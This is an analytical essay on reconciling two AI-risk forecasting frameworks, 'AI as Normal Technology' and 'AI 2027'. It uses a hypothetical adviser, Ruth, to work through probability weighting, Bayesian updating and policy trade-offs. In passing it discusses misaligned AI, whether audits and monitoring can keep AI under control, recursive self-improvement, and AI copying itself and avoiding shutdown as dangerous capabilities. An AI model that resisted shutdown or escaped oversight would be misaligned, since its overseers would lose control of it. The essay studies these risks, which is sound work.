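Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a view close to the economists' in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades, and they compare it with electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The large gains came after factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked in them.

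Their central concept is diffusion, the process by which a technology spreads through society. Researchers may invent a better method quickly, but companies still have to build products with it, and users have to change their habits and sometimes their organisations. Each stage limits how fast the technology can spread, especially where mistakes are dangerous. One company's tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had let it rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help catch the illness early.

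Cases like this make Narayanan and Kapoor distrust benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to score AI systems. They would rather know how much people use AI at work and what for. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people can keep control of AI through familiar means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. It describes as "speculative" the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. It does not estimate the probability, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

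They therefore forecast mostly in words. In a joint essay published in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. In a July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In September, he predicted no sudden break even if AI could do every well-defined task in most cognitive jobs, because people would still do the hard-to-specify work between the tasks.

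### AI as a workforce that improves itself

Ruth's former colleagues are closer to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its report *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The report is a detailed story about the next few years with two endings, one in which the race between developers continues and one in which they slow down.

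The central concept is a feedback loop in which, once AI can do AI research, each improvement speeds up work on the next. The group fears that developers will fail to align the resulting systems, and that other ways of controlling AI will stop working as it becomes more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with a machine that factories had to adapt to, while this group defines its milestones by comparing AI with staff. One milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

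The group looks for evidence in how fast AI is improving and how much of the research AI does. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the original story with events and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the group's forecast as of 10 November. They all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

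The biggest influence on this forecast was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under the group's most aggressive model.

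The group's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. According to Asterisk, when *AI 2027* came out, three members' median dates for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November 2025 they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The next spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, an earlier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes. A person can therefore give very different forecasts within a year while staying in the same framework.

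### One chart and two readings

AI researchers have interpreted the same chart differently, much as people do with the fish picture. In September 2026, Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research and development AI performs at different levels of automation. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. Narayanan thought the chart gave no sign that an intelligence explosion was close.

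He argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of automating a whole process, which is itself several steps short of faster progress and of AI that improves itself. He cited software engineering as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much better off the users of their software are.

METR's estimate challenges this argument because it concerns the speed of progress itself, not just the amount of work AI does. Narayanan had already argued that real progress only becomes clear in retrospect, so people who try to measure it as it happens end up measuring productivity instead. That is a reasonable reply, but anyone who relies on it should say how long they would wait before accepting that progress had sped up.

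Ruth can give either reading of the chart fluently, but we can't tell whether she believes both until we know what makes her choose one.

### What would change in Ruth's judgement

Her cues would probably be words, people and places. "Takeoff" and "alignment" belong mainly to one framework, and "diffusion" and "resilience" to the other. The logo on an invitation or an essay she had just read might also cue one of the frameworks.

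Ruth's policy advice might change along with her forecast. Among her former colleagues, she might think of METR's estimate and favour strict limits on who can build powerful AI. With the economists, she might think of working hours and favour open models that anyone can use for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay that these policies can undermine each other. Limits that help contain a superintelligence also concentrate power in a few companies, while open models spread power but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. A department that followed one recommendation from Ruth in March and the other in April could end up worse off than if it had followed only one.

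The accounts of biculturals predict different patterns in her answers. According to the linking account in the table, people who have to satisfy a mixed audience learn to connect its two perspectives.

| Account | What she tells the two groups | What she writes down in private | How she responds to METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 40% and 3%, both sincerely | Whichever number fits the last cue | The 40% rises, and the 3% may not move |
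| Hybrid | One number | The same number | The number may change, but she can't easily say which framework's reasoning changed it |
| Linking | One number, with reasons from both frameworks | The same number | She says which step in her reasoning it affects |
| Sceptical | 40% and 3%, to suit the listener | One number, whatever the last cue | Her private number changes, and she decides whom to tell |

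Ruth could say 20% to everyone because she has weighed both frameworks, or because she picked up a vague 20% from a podcast, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

Someone fluent in both frameworks might also shift in the opposite direction from the cue. The biculturals whose answers became less Chinese after seeing Chinese pictures were those who defined themselves partly as not Chinese. AI researchers have camps too, and one who thinks of herself as "not one of the doomers" might give a lower estimate of AI risk after an afternoon with people who are very worried.

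### Where the analogy is weak

The thin evidence that biculturals form a hybrid frame comes from people who met both cultures at home as children, and nobody grew up with these two AI risk frameworks. Ruth learned them as an adult, from texts with explicit assumptions, and has heard clever people attack each one. She can also recall what she said last week and ask herself why. All this makes her less likely to alternate between the frameworks for years without noticing, as someone might with two habits of explaining other people's behaviour.

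But adults can acquire habits of thought too. Someone who has spent ten years among people who worry about misaligned AI may see a new model as a warning before considering any argument. The analogy fits that person better than it fits someone who read both essays last month and can summarise them well.

The parts of an AI risk framework may also be more closely connected than the parts of a culture. Hong and colleagues described a culture as a loose network of small theories, so a cue could change one without affecting the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describe a worldview about AI as a bundle of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of reading evidence that reinforce one another. They warn that people who mix the two views risk ending up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge".

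If they are right, a cue that changes Ruth's forecast should also change how she reads the Anthropic chart and which policies she prefers. If only her forecast changes, her views are less closely linked than they think, or she may have been repeating a number she had heard recently.

Being fluent in both frameworks is harder than it sounds. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the reply mostly misses their argument, because it treats recursive self-improvement as a central disagreement and they don't. They think the limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI could not remove those limits by improving its own design. Someone who can't explain why only one side considers recursive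 self-improvement central has probably absorbed only one of the frameworks.

### Why consistency matters more here

The question about the cartoon fish has no right answer, but Ruth has given two different probabilities for the same event by the same date, based on the same evidence.

A bet shows the problem with this. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the event happens. After lunch with the economists, Ruth should be willing to sell one for £3, and that evening, with her old friends, to buy it back for £40. She would then have lost £37 whether or not the event happens, and a colleague who knew her habits could repeat the trade every week.

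But some apparent contradictions are harmless. Ruth could tell her friends that AI will soon do most AI research and tell the economists that productivity will take decades to respond. Both could be true, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. She could also be unsure which framework is right and give everyone the same 20% estimate, which is ordinary uncertainty. And she could follow Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice without sharing their forecast, because they offer "normal technology" partly as a recommendation about how to treat AI.

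Vocabulary can also hide real agreement or disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor consider "superintelligence" incoherent as people usually define it, so Ruth's answer about it might change because the economists understand the question differently. Her question about top experts is better because it compares an expectation that humans will remain better at many jobs for 50 years with a forecast of 35–65% before 2028, but it still needs a definition of "virtually all tasks".

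### Evidence from the debate itself

No experiment appears to have presented AI researchers with one framework or the other and then measured whether their forecasts changed. The existing evidence comes from people who argued with the other side, co-wrote with them, or borrowed their ideas.

In the best-known exercise of this kind, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other, even though they worked together to find the questions that divided them.

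If hearing the other side's arguments were enough to change which frame people use to make judgements, the two groups should have moved more than that. But the researchers had chosen people who disagreed, and most of them probably held one framework and knew the other as a critic would, so the result is only weak evidence about someone like Ruth.

The Asterisk essay grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where people from both sides looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. The essay lists 11 points of agreement. All the authors thought that AI would remain a normal technology until it could match top humans at almost everything, and that it would not be normal if it reached that point within a decade. They also agreed that developers should be transparent about safety and that AI should not control critical systems.

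The text went through several drafts until every author was satisfied, so they were accountable to a mixed audience. Even so, it repeatedly specifies which of them believes what, and each side still has its own long-run forecast. It is a good example of people who hold one framework each and find common ground, but not of one person holding both.

The workshop also suggests why switching between frameworks might go unnoticed. If both frameworks predict much the same for the next few years, someone who switches will give everyone the same answer about those years. In 2025 all the authors thought AI of this kind would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, the AI Futures Project gave roughly even odds of something very similar before 2028, so a question about 2027 can now reveal a switch that it would have missed at the workshop.

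Two writers do use both sets of arguments. One is the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about jobs but thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify extraordinary government action. They reply to him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). Thompson's position may be wrong, but it is consistent. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and they use different arguments for their own case on safety. Thompson uses each framework for a different question, like the people who explained one illness by both a virus and witchcraft.

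The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel instead divides the arguments by time. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 but says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which limits their usefulness at work. Both men state their whole position in public, where either camp can object. Published essays are a poor place to look for alternation, because someone who privately tells each camp what seems true when they are with that camp would leave no such record.

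### Tests Ruth could run on herself

Ruth could start by forecasting the same event after reading each side. She should choose texts she already knows well, because new evidence would be a good reason to change her forecast. She would hold eight sessions, two weeks apart, with four for each side in an order drawn by lot. Each time, she would answer the question among a dozen others and put the answer away without looking at her earlier ones.

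If the reading makes no difference, the chance that her four highest answers will all follow the same side's text is 1 in 35. Drawing lots also keeps the news from systematically favouring either side. But Ruth knows what the test is for and may lean towards the answer she hopes to find. It would help if a colleague chose the passages and the other questions, so that she had less idea which answer mattered.

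Answers that shift toward the text she has just read would suggest that she alternates between the frameworks, while a shift away from it would suggest that she is reacting against a camp. Steady answers are harder to interpret, since she may have combined the frameworks, believe only one, or remember what she wrote last time. A small shift, such as moving a date by a few months, could just mean that she trusts a different calculation that day, because the different methods in Lifland and colleagues' update put the superhuman AI researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028.

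Ruth could also write down in advance what evidence would change her mind, once after a day with each group. High benchmark scores would be a poor choice because they barely favour either framework. In their joint essay, both sides thought it possible that AI would outscore experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. Recursive self-improvement is a better test, because Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves it. According to a commenter in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer*, Narayanan would also significantly change his assessment if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. To use that test, Ruth would have to specify which errands the assistant must manage and how often it may fail.

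If her two lists are the same, she has one standard of evidence even if her tone varies. If she lists research speed after one day and working hours after the other, the framework she is using may affect what she looks for as well as what she concludes. When some of the listed evidence arrives, she should check both of her answers. If METR's estimate had raised her answer to her friends from 25% to 40% but left her answer to the economists at 3%, she would have learned something in one setting and failed to use it in the other.

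The simplest test is for her to send both groups the same email, giving one number with one definition and one date. She can explain the number to the economists in terms of working hours and to her friends in terms of research speed, as long as it doesn't change. If she finds this easy and the number matches what she had written privately, her earlier answers probably reflected tact or imprecise wording.

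She may instead want to lower the number before the economists see it. If she is worried about looking foolish, she has a belief and is hiding it. But if 40% stops seeming right to her when she imagines the economists reading it, and 3% seems just as wrong when she imagines her friends reading it, she doesn't yet have a forecast to give the minister.

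## What integrating two AI risk frameworks would require

Suppose the minister asks Ruth how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2035, meaning one that kills at least a million people. She says 1% when she reasons as the economists do, in the normal-technology framework, and 30% when she reasons as her former colleagues do, in the superintelligence framework. These numbers are invented, like the rest of Ruth's figures. The 1% is her own estimate, because Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability.

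### What alternating costs

Ruth would lose money by betting on these two forecasts, just as she would with her earlier 40% and 3%. Suppose that after an evening with her former colleagues, she pays 29 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the catastrophe happens. The next day, after lunch with the economists, she sells it for 2 cents. She has lost 27 cents whether or not the catastrophe happens, though she expected each trade to gain her one cent.

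Ruth would have had a good reason to take 2 cents, even at a loss, if she had learned overnight that a new method made AI much easier to control, but she learned nothing between the two trades.

Ruth could protect herself by never betting, but her department can't avoid decisions so easily. Being consistent isn't enough either, because someone who says 1% to everybody would lose nothing on this pair of trades and could still be badly wrong.

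### One forecast from two

Ruth could admit that she doesn't know which framework is right, and weight each forecast by the probability that its framework is the right one. Suppose she gives the normal-technology framework a weight of 0.7 and the superintelligence framework 0.3:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 30% = 0.7% + 9% = 9.7%

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) apply the same formula to scientific estimates of risk. They argue that a report's estimate of a one in a billion chance of disaster holds only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is. The overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

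The higher forecast similarly dominates Ruth's answer, supplying 9 of her 9.7 percentage points. Lowering the other forecast from 1% to 0.1% would change her answer by less than a point, so she would do better to examine the 30% forecast and the 0.3 weight she gives it.

Ord and colleagues assess whether an argument is sound by asking separately about its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. For her 1% estimate, Ruth might put the chances that these are adequate at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.97, which multiply to about 0.7. Those numbers are still judgements, but a critic can see which one to dispute.

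Even if the argument for 1% fails, the superintelligence framework could also be wrong. Ruth could reserve a tenth of the weight for the possibility that both are wrong and reduce the two frameworks' weights to 0.63 and 0.27. The frameworks would then contribute 8.7 points, and the reserve could add anything from 0 to 10 more, depending on how dangerous the world is if both are wrong.

### Updating on a checkable event

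To change the weights for a good reason, Ruth needs an event that is more likely under one framework than the other. One candidate comes from Narayanan and Kapoor, who repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a suitable contest. In spring 2026 it compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on 99 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, AI has probably matched the best human forecasters on the institute's benchmark, so the open question is whether it will clearly surpass them. Ruth could define her event as the bots beating the professionals in two consecutive seasons before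 the end of 2027, each time by more than chance would explain.

She gives this a probability of 0.2 if the normal-technology framework is right and 0.6 if the superintelligence framework is right. If it happens, she updates as follows.

| Step | Normal technology | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before the event | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Probability of the event | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Weight × probability | 0.14 | 0.18 |
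| Weight after the event (divide by 0.32) | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Risk of catastrophe by 2035 | 1% | 30% |
| Contribution to the new forecast | 0.4 points | 16.9 points |

The overall probability she had assigned to the event was 0.32, the sum of 0.14 and 0.18. Dividing by it makes the new weights add up to 1. Her forecast rises from 9.7% to about 17.3%.

If the bots fail to pull ahead, the same steps give weights of 0.82 and 0.18 and a forecast of 6.1%. Ruth has to accept that drop in advance, because she isn't treating the contest as a test if she would raise her forecast after one result but not lower it after the other.

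The calculation also assumes that the event leaves the two conditional risks at 1% and 30%, but it might change them. Better forecasts could help governments see dangers coming, or the bots' success could mean that AI is more advanced than even Ruth's former colleagues thought. If the event raised their 30% to 40%, her new forecast would be about 22.9%.

Real events may also be less informative than this one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, worried and sceptical forecasters spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

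*Improving judgments of existential risk* similarly argues that short-run forecasts help only if the events they track are real precursors of the long-run danger. If AI beat people at predicting elections, that would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's view of human ability, but it would be weak evidence about whether people can keep control of AI. Ruth's 0.2 and 0.6 may therefore be too far apart.

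### Different ways to average

A weighted average is the right calculation if one of the two frameworks is correct and Ruth doesn't know which. If she instead wants a compromise between two experts who have studied the same evidence, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests logarithmic pooling. This method converts each probability to odds, takes the weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, Ruth's 1% and 30% combine to about 3.0%, compared with 9.7% from the weighted average of the probabilities.

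The results of other methods differ even more. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If the rest of each expert's judgement is ignorance, their combined confidence is 32%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule. Ruth therefore has to tell the minister how she combined the forecasts, and she should choose the method before she sees the result.

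### Giving each framework its own questions

Ruth could state which framework she uses for which question, instead of weighting the two. She could use the normal-technology framework until AI matches top humans at almost everything, which is the threshold both sides set in their joint Asterisk essay.

This rule doesn't answer the minister's question, because AI might cross that line before 2035, and Ruth has to estimate the chance that it will. If she says 30%, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 30% if AI crosses the line and 1% if it doesn't, she gets 9.7% again. But the weight now has a clearer meaning, since people can argue more easily about the chance that AI will cross a defined line than about the chance that a worldview is right.

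Ruth would also need to know when AI has crossed the line. Narayanan and Kapoor think people might not recognise "AGI", or human-level general AI, even after someone had built it. The AI Futures Project's members add in a footnote to the joint essay that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier. A rule that depends on recognising the line could leave Ruth using the wrong framework when the choice matters most. She would do better with a sign she can check, such as a leading developer running its research for three months without human researchers.

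Ruth's rule for deciding which framework governs a question is useless if she makes it up after learning the answer. Suppose the bots beat the professionals, and she then decides that the normal-technology framework was only ever about the economy. She would have counted a loss for the bots in that framework's favour, so no result could count against it. To prevent this, she could write down and date the rule before she knows the result, and ask a colleague to apply it to a dozen new questions without her help. If the colleague can't tell which framework governs which question, the rule is too vague.

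Researchers who run studies with their opponents sometimes find, through testing, a rule for when each side's view applies. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed such researchers. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. One person in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

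### One causal story

Ruth could also combine parts of both frameworks into a single account of how a catastrophe would happen. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about how fast and how far it will go. Using this distinction, Ruth could take the direction from one framework and the speed from the other.

Suppose Ruth gives a 60% chance that AI will automate most AI research early enough to affect what happens by 2035. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that AI will then outperform people at almost everything before 2035, and if that happens, a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2035. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance that all three happen.

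An advantage of this method is that evidence changes only the step it concerns. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is evidence about whether AI can automate AI research, but not about whether that would lead to AI that beats experts in every field. Sceptics think the latter will require data from outside AI research. If Tadepalli is right, Ruth could raise the automation step from 0.6 to 0.8 and leave the other steps alone, for a new total of 12%. If she had used METR's estimate to shift weight between whole frameworks, she would also have become more confident in the disputed step without any evidence about it.

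The steps also help locate disagreements. In the institute's study, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The two groups differed more about when AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

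Parts from different frameworks may not fit together, though. Ruth might accept her former colleagues' forecast of fast progress but lower the last number because Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI without solving alignment. But they don't expect their framework to hold if AI matches top humans at everything within the decade, so she would need a separate argument that the controls would still work in that case.

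A chain like this also covers only one route to catastrophe, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that less powerful AI might pose existential risks in other ways. A coherent story can still be false, like the one about the witch who puts an infected person in someone's path.

### Acting without agreement

Ruth may be able to make some decisions without committing to one forecast. In the joint essay, both sides support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, legal protection for outside safety researchers, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. Ruth could recommend all of these measures before settling on any weights. Narayanan and Kapoor consider common ground on policy more important than agreement in beliefs.

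She still has to advise on questions where the frameworks support opposite policies, such as whether to restrict powerful models or let anyone use them. A moderate policy may not follow from a forecast of 9.7%, even though the forecast sounds moderate. The invented harm scores below show why.

| Policy | Harm if AI is normal | Harm if superintelligence is coming | Expected harm at 0.7 and 0.3 | Expected harm after the update |
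|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open models | 10 | 80 | 31.0 | 49.4 |
| Strict limits | 40 | 20 | 34.0 | 28.8 |
| Partial limits | 35 | 70 | 45.5 | 54.7 |

Open models are slightly ahead with the original weights, and strict limits are well ahead after the bots win. Partial limits are the worst option both times because they concentrate power in a few companies while leaving enough models open to make a superintelligence hard to contain. Ruth can see this only if she works out each policy's effects under each framework before averaging.

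### Where neutral weights could come from

The hardest problem is that Ruth may have no neutral way to choose 0.7 and 0.3. The AI Futures Project calls its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic". In the institute's study, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the fact that many species have died out after a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. To set her weights, Ruth has to decide how much such arguments should count, which is part of the dispute. She may decide one way with the economists and another with her former colleagues, and she would then be alternating between sets of weights instead of between forecasts.

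People in the two camps also disagree about things they can already observe, such as how fast AI is spreading, and about what "outperform humans" means. Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project responded to the forecasting prediction by arguing that evolution had no particular reason to make people as good at forecasting as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they mean what trained people can do with their tools, including AI. Unless Ruth specifies the tools, her 0.2 and 0.6 could refer to different comparisons.

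The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same prior probabilities, and have common knowledge of each other's rationality and conclusions, must reach the same conclusion. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* calls the assumption of identical priors problematic. Aumann's theorem doesn't help Ruth, because the two frameworks give her different priors.

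One reply is that people don't need to share weights if they share predictions. Suppose both camps accept Ruth's probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 and her definition of the contest, including a rule that the professionals may use any tool they like. If the bots win, everyone should triple the odds they give the superintelligence framework. Someone who started at 0.1 would move to 0.25, and someone who started at 0.5 would move to 0.75. Enough such events would bring their forecasts together.

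Those events are hard to find because each group in the institute's study wanted to know different things. The worried group's best questions were mainly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to develop their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a system for evaluating AI agents, into an early warning of when agents become capable enough to transform particular fields. This work might supply better tests, but few may be available in time for the minister.

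Ruth could also use a range of weights. If she gives the superintelligence framework a weight between 0.1 and 0.5, her forecast runs from 3.9% to 15.5%. With the harm scores above, strict limits are better than open models whenever that weight is more than a third, so the range doesn't settle the choice. If the bots won, the range would become 0.25 to 0.75, which still doesn't settle it. A second, independent event with the same probabilities would move the range to between 0.5 and 0.9. Strict limits would then be better across the whole range, so people who still disagreed about the weight could agree on the policy.

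Somebody still has to choose the ends of the range. A range from 0 to 1 would favour neither side, but evidence could never narrow it, because a weight of 0 always stays at 0.

Finally, Ruth could report both forecasts along with her weights, so that a minister who disagrees with the weights can redo the sum. Lohn would have her add how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn uses the example of a die with only three visible faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six, though someone asked for a single probability might reasonably say one in three. Similarly, a forecast of 30% can rest on plenty of evidence or on almost none. Lohn shows that two groups could see equally strong evidence for a catastrophe and still give probabilities that differ by a factor of 250, because they disagree about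 the evidence against it.

However, the minister still has to make a decision after reading both forecasts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that people have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities when doing nothing is just one of the options. If Ruth doesn't weight the forecasts, the minister will have to, and may pick whichever one suits the budget.

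### What biculturals can teach Ruth

The most useful idea from the research on biculturals is the mixed audience that Tadmor and Tetlock describe. Ruth meets her two audiences separately, so she should explain her weights to people from both groups in the same meeting. Tadmor and Tetlock also suggest that employers can make people accountable to a mixed audience through what they reward. Ruth's department could require one reviewer from each group to approve her method, but not her number, before the contest starts.

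They also warn that heavy outside pressure to adopt a view can push a person in the opposite direction. They expect people to become evasive when two outlooks are very far apart. Ruth should watch for this, since giving the minister two forecasts without weights could be a respectable way to avoid making the decision.

The research doesn't show how much weight each framework should get. Tadmor and Tetlock mainly discuss conflicts between values, where a compromise can be right because both values matter, but satisfying both sides doesn't make a forecast more accurate.

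Understanding the other side also doesn't necessarily produce agreement. The two groups in the institute's study could summarise each other's arguments well but hardly converged. Many participants who changed their forecasts did not attribute the change to those arguments. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. Ruth should write down her weights before she hears anyone else's.
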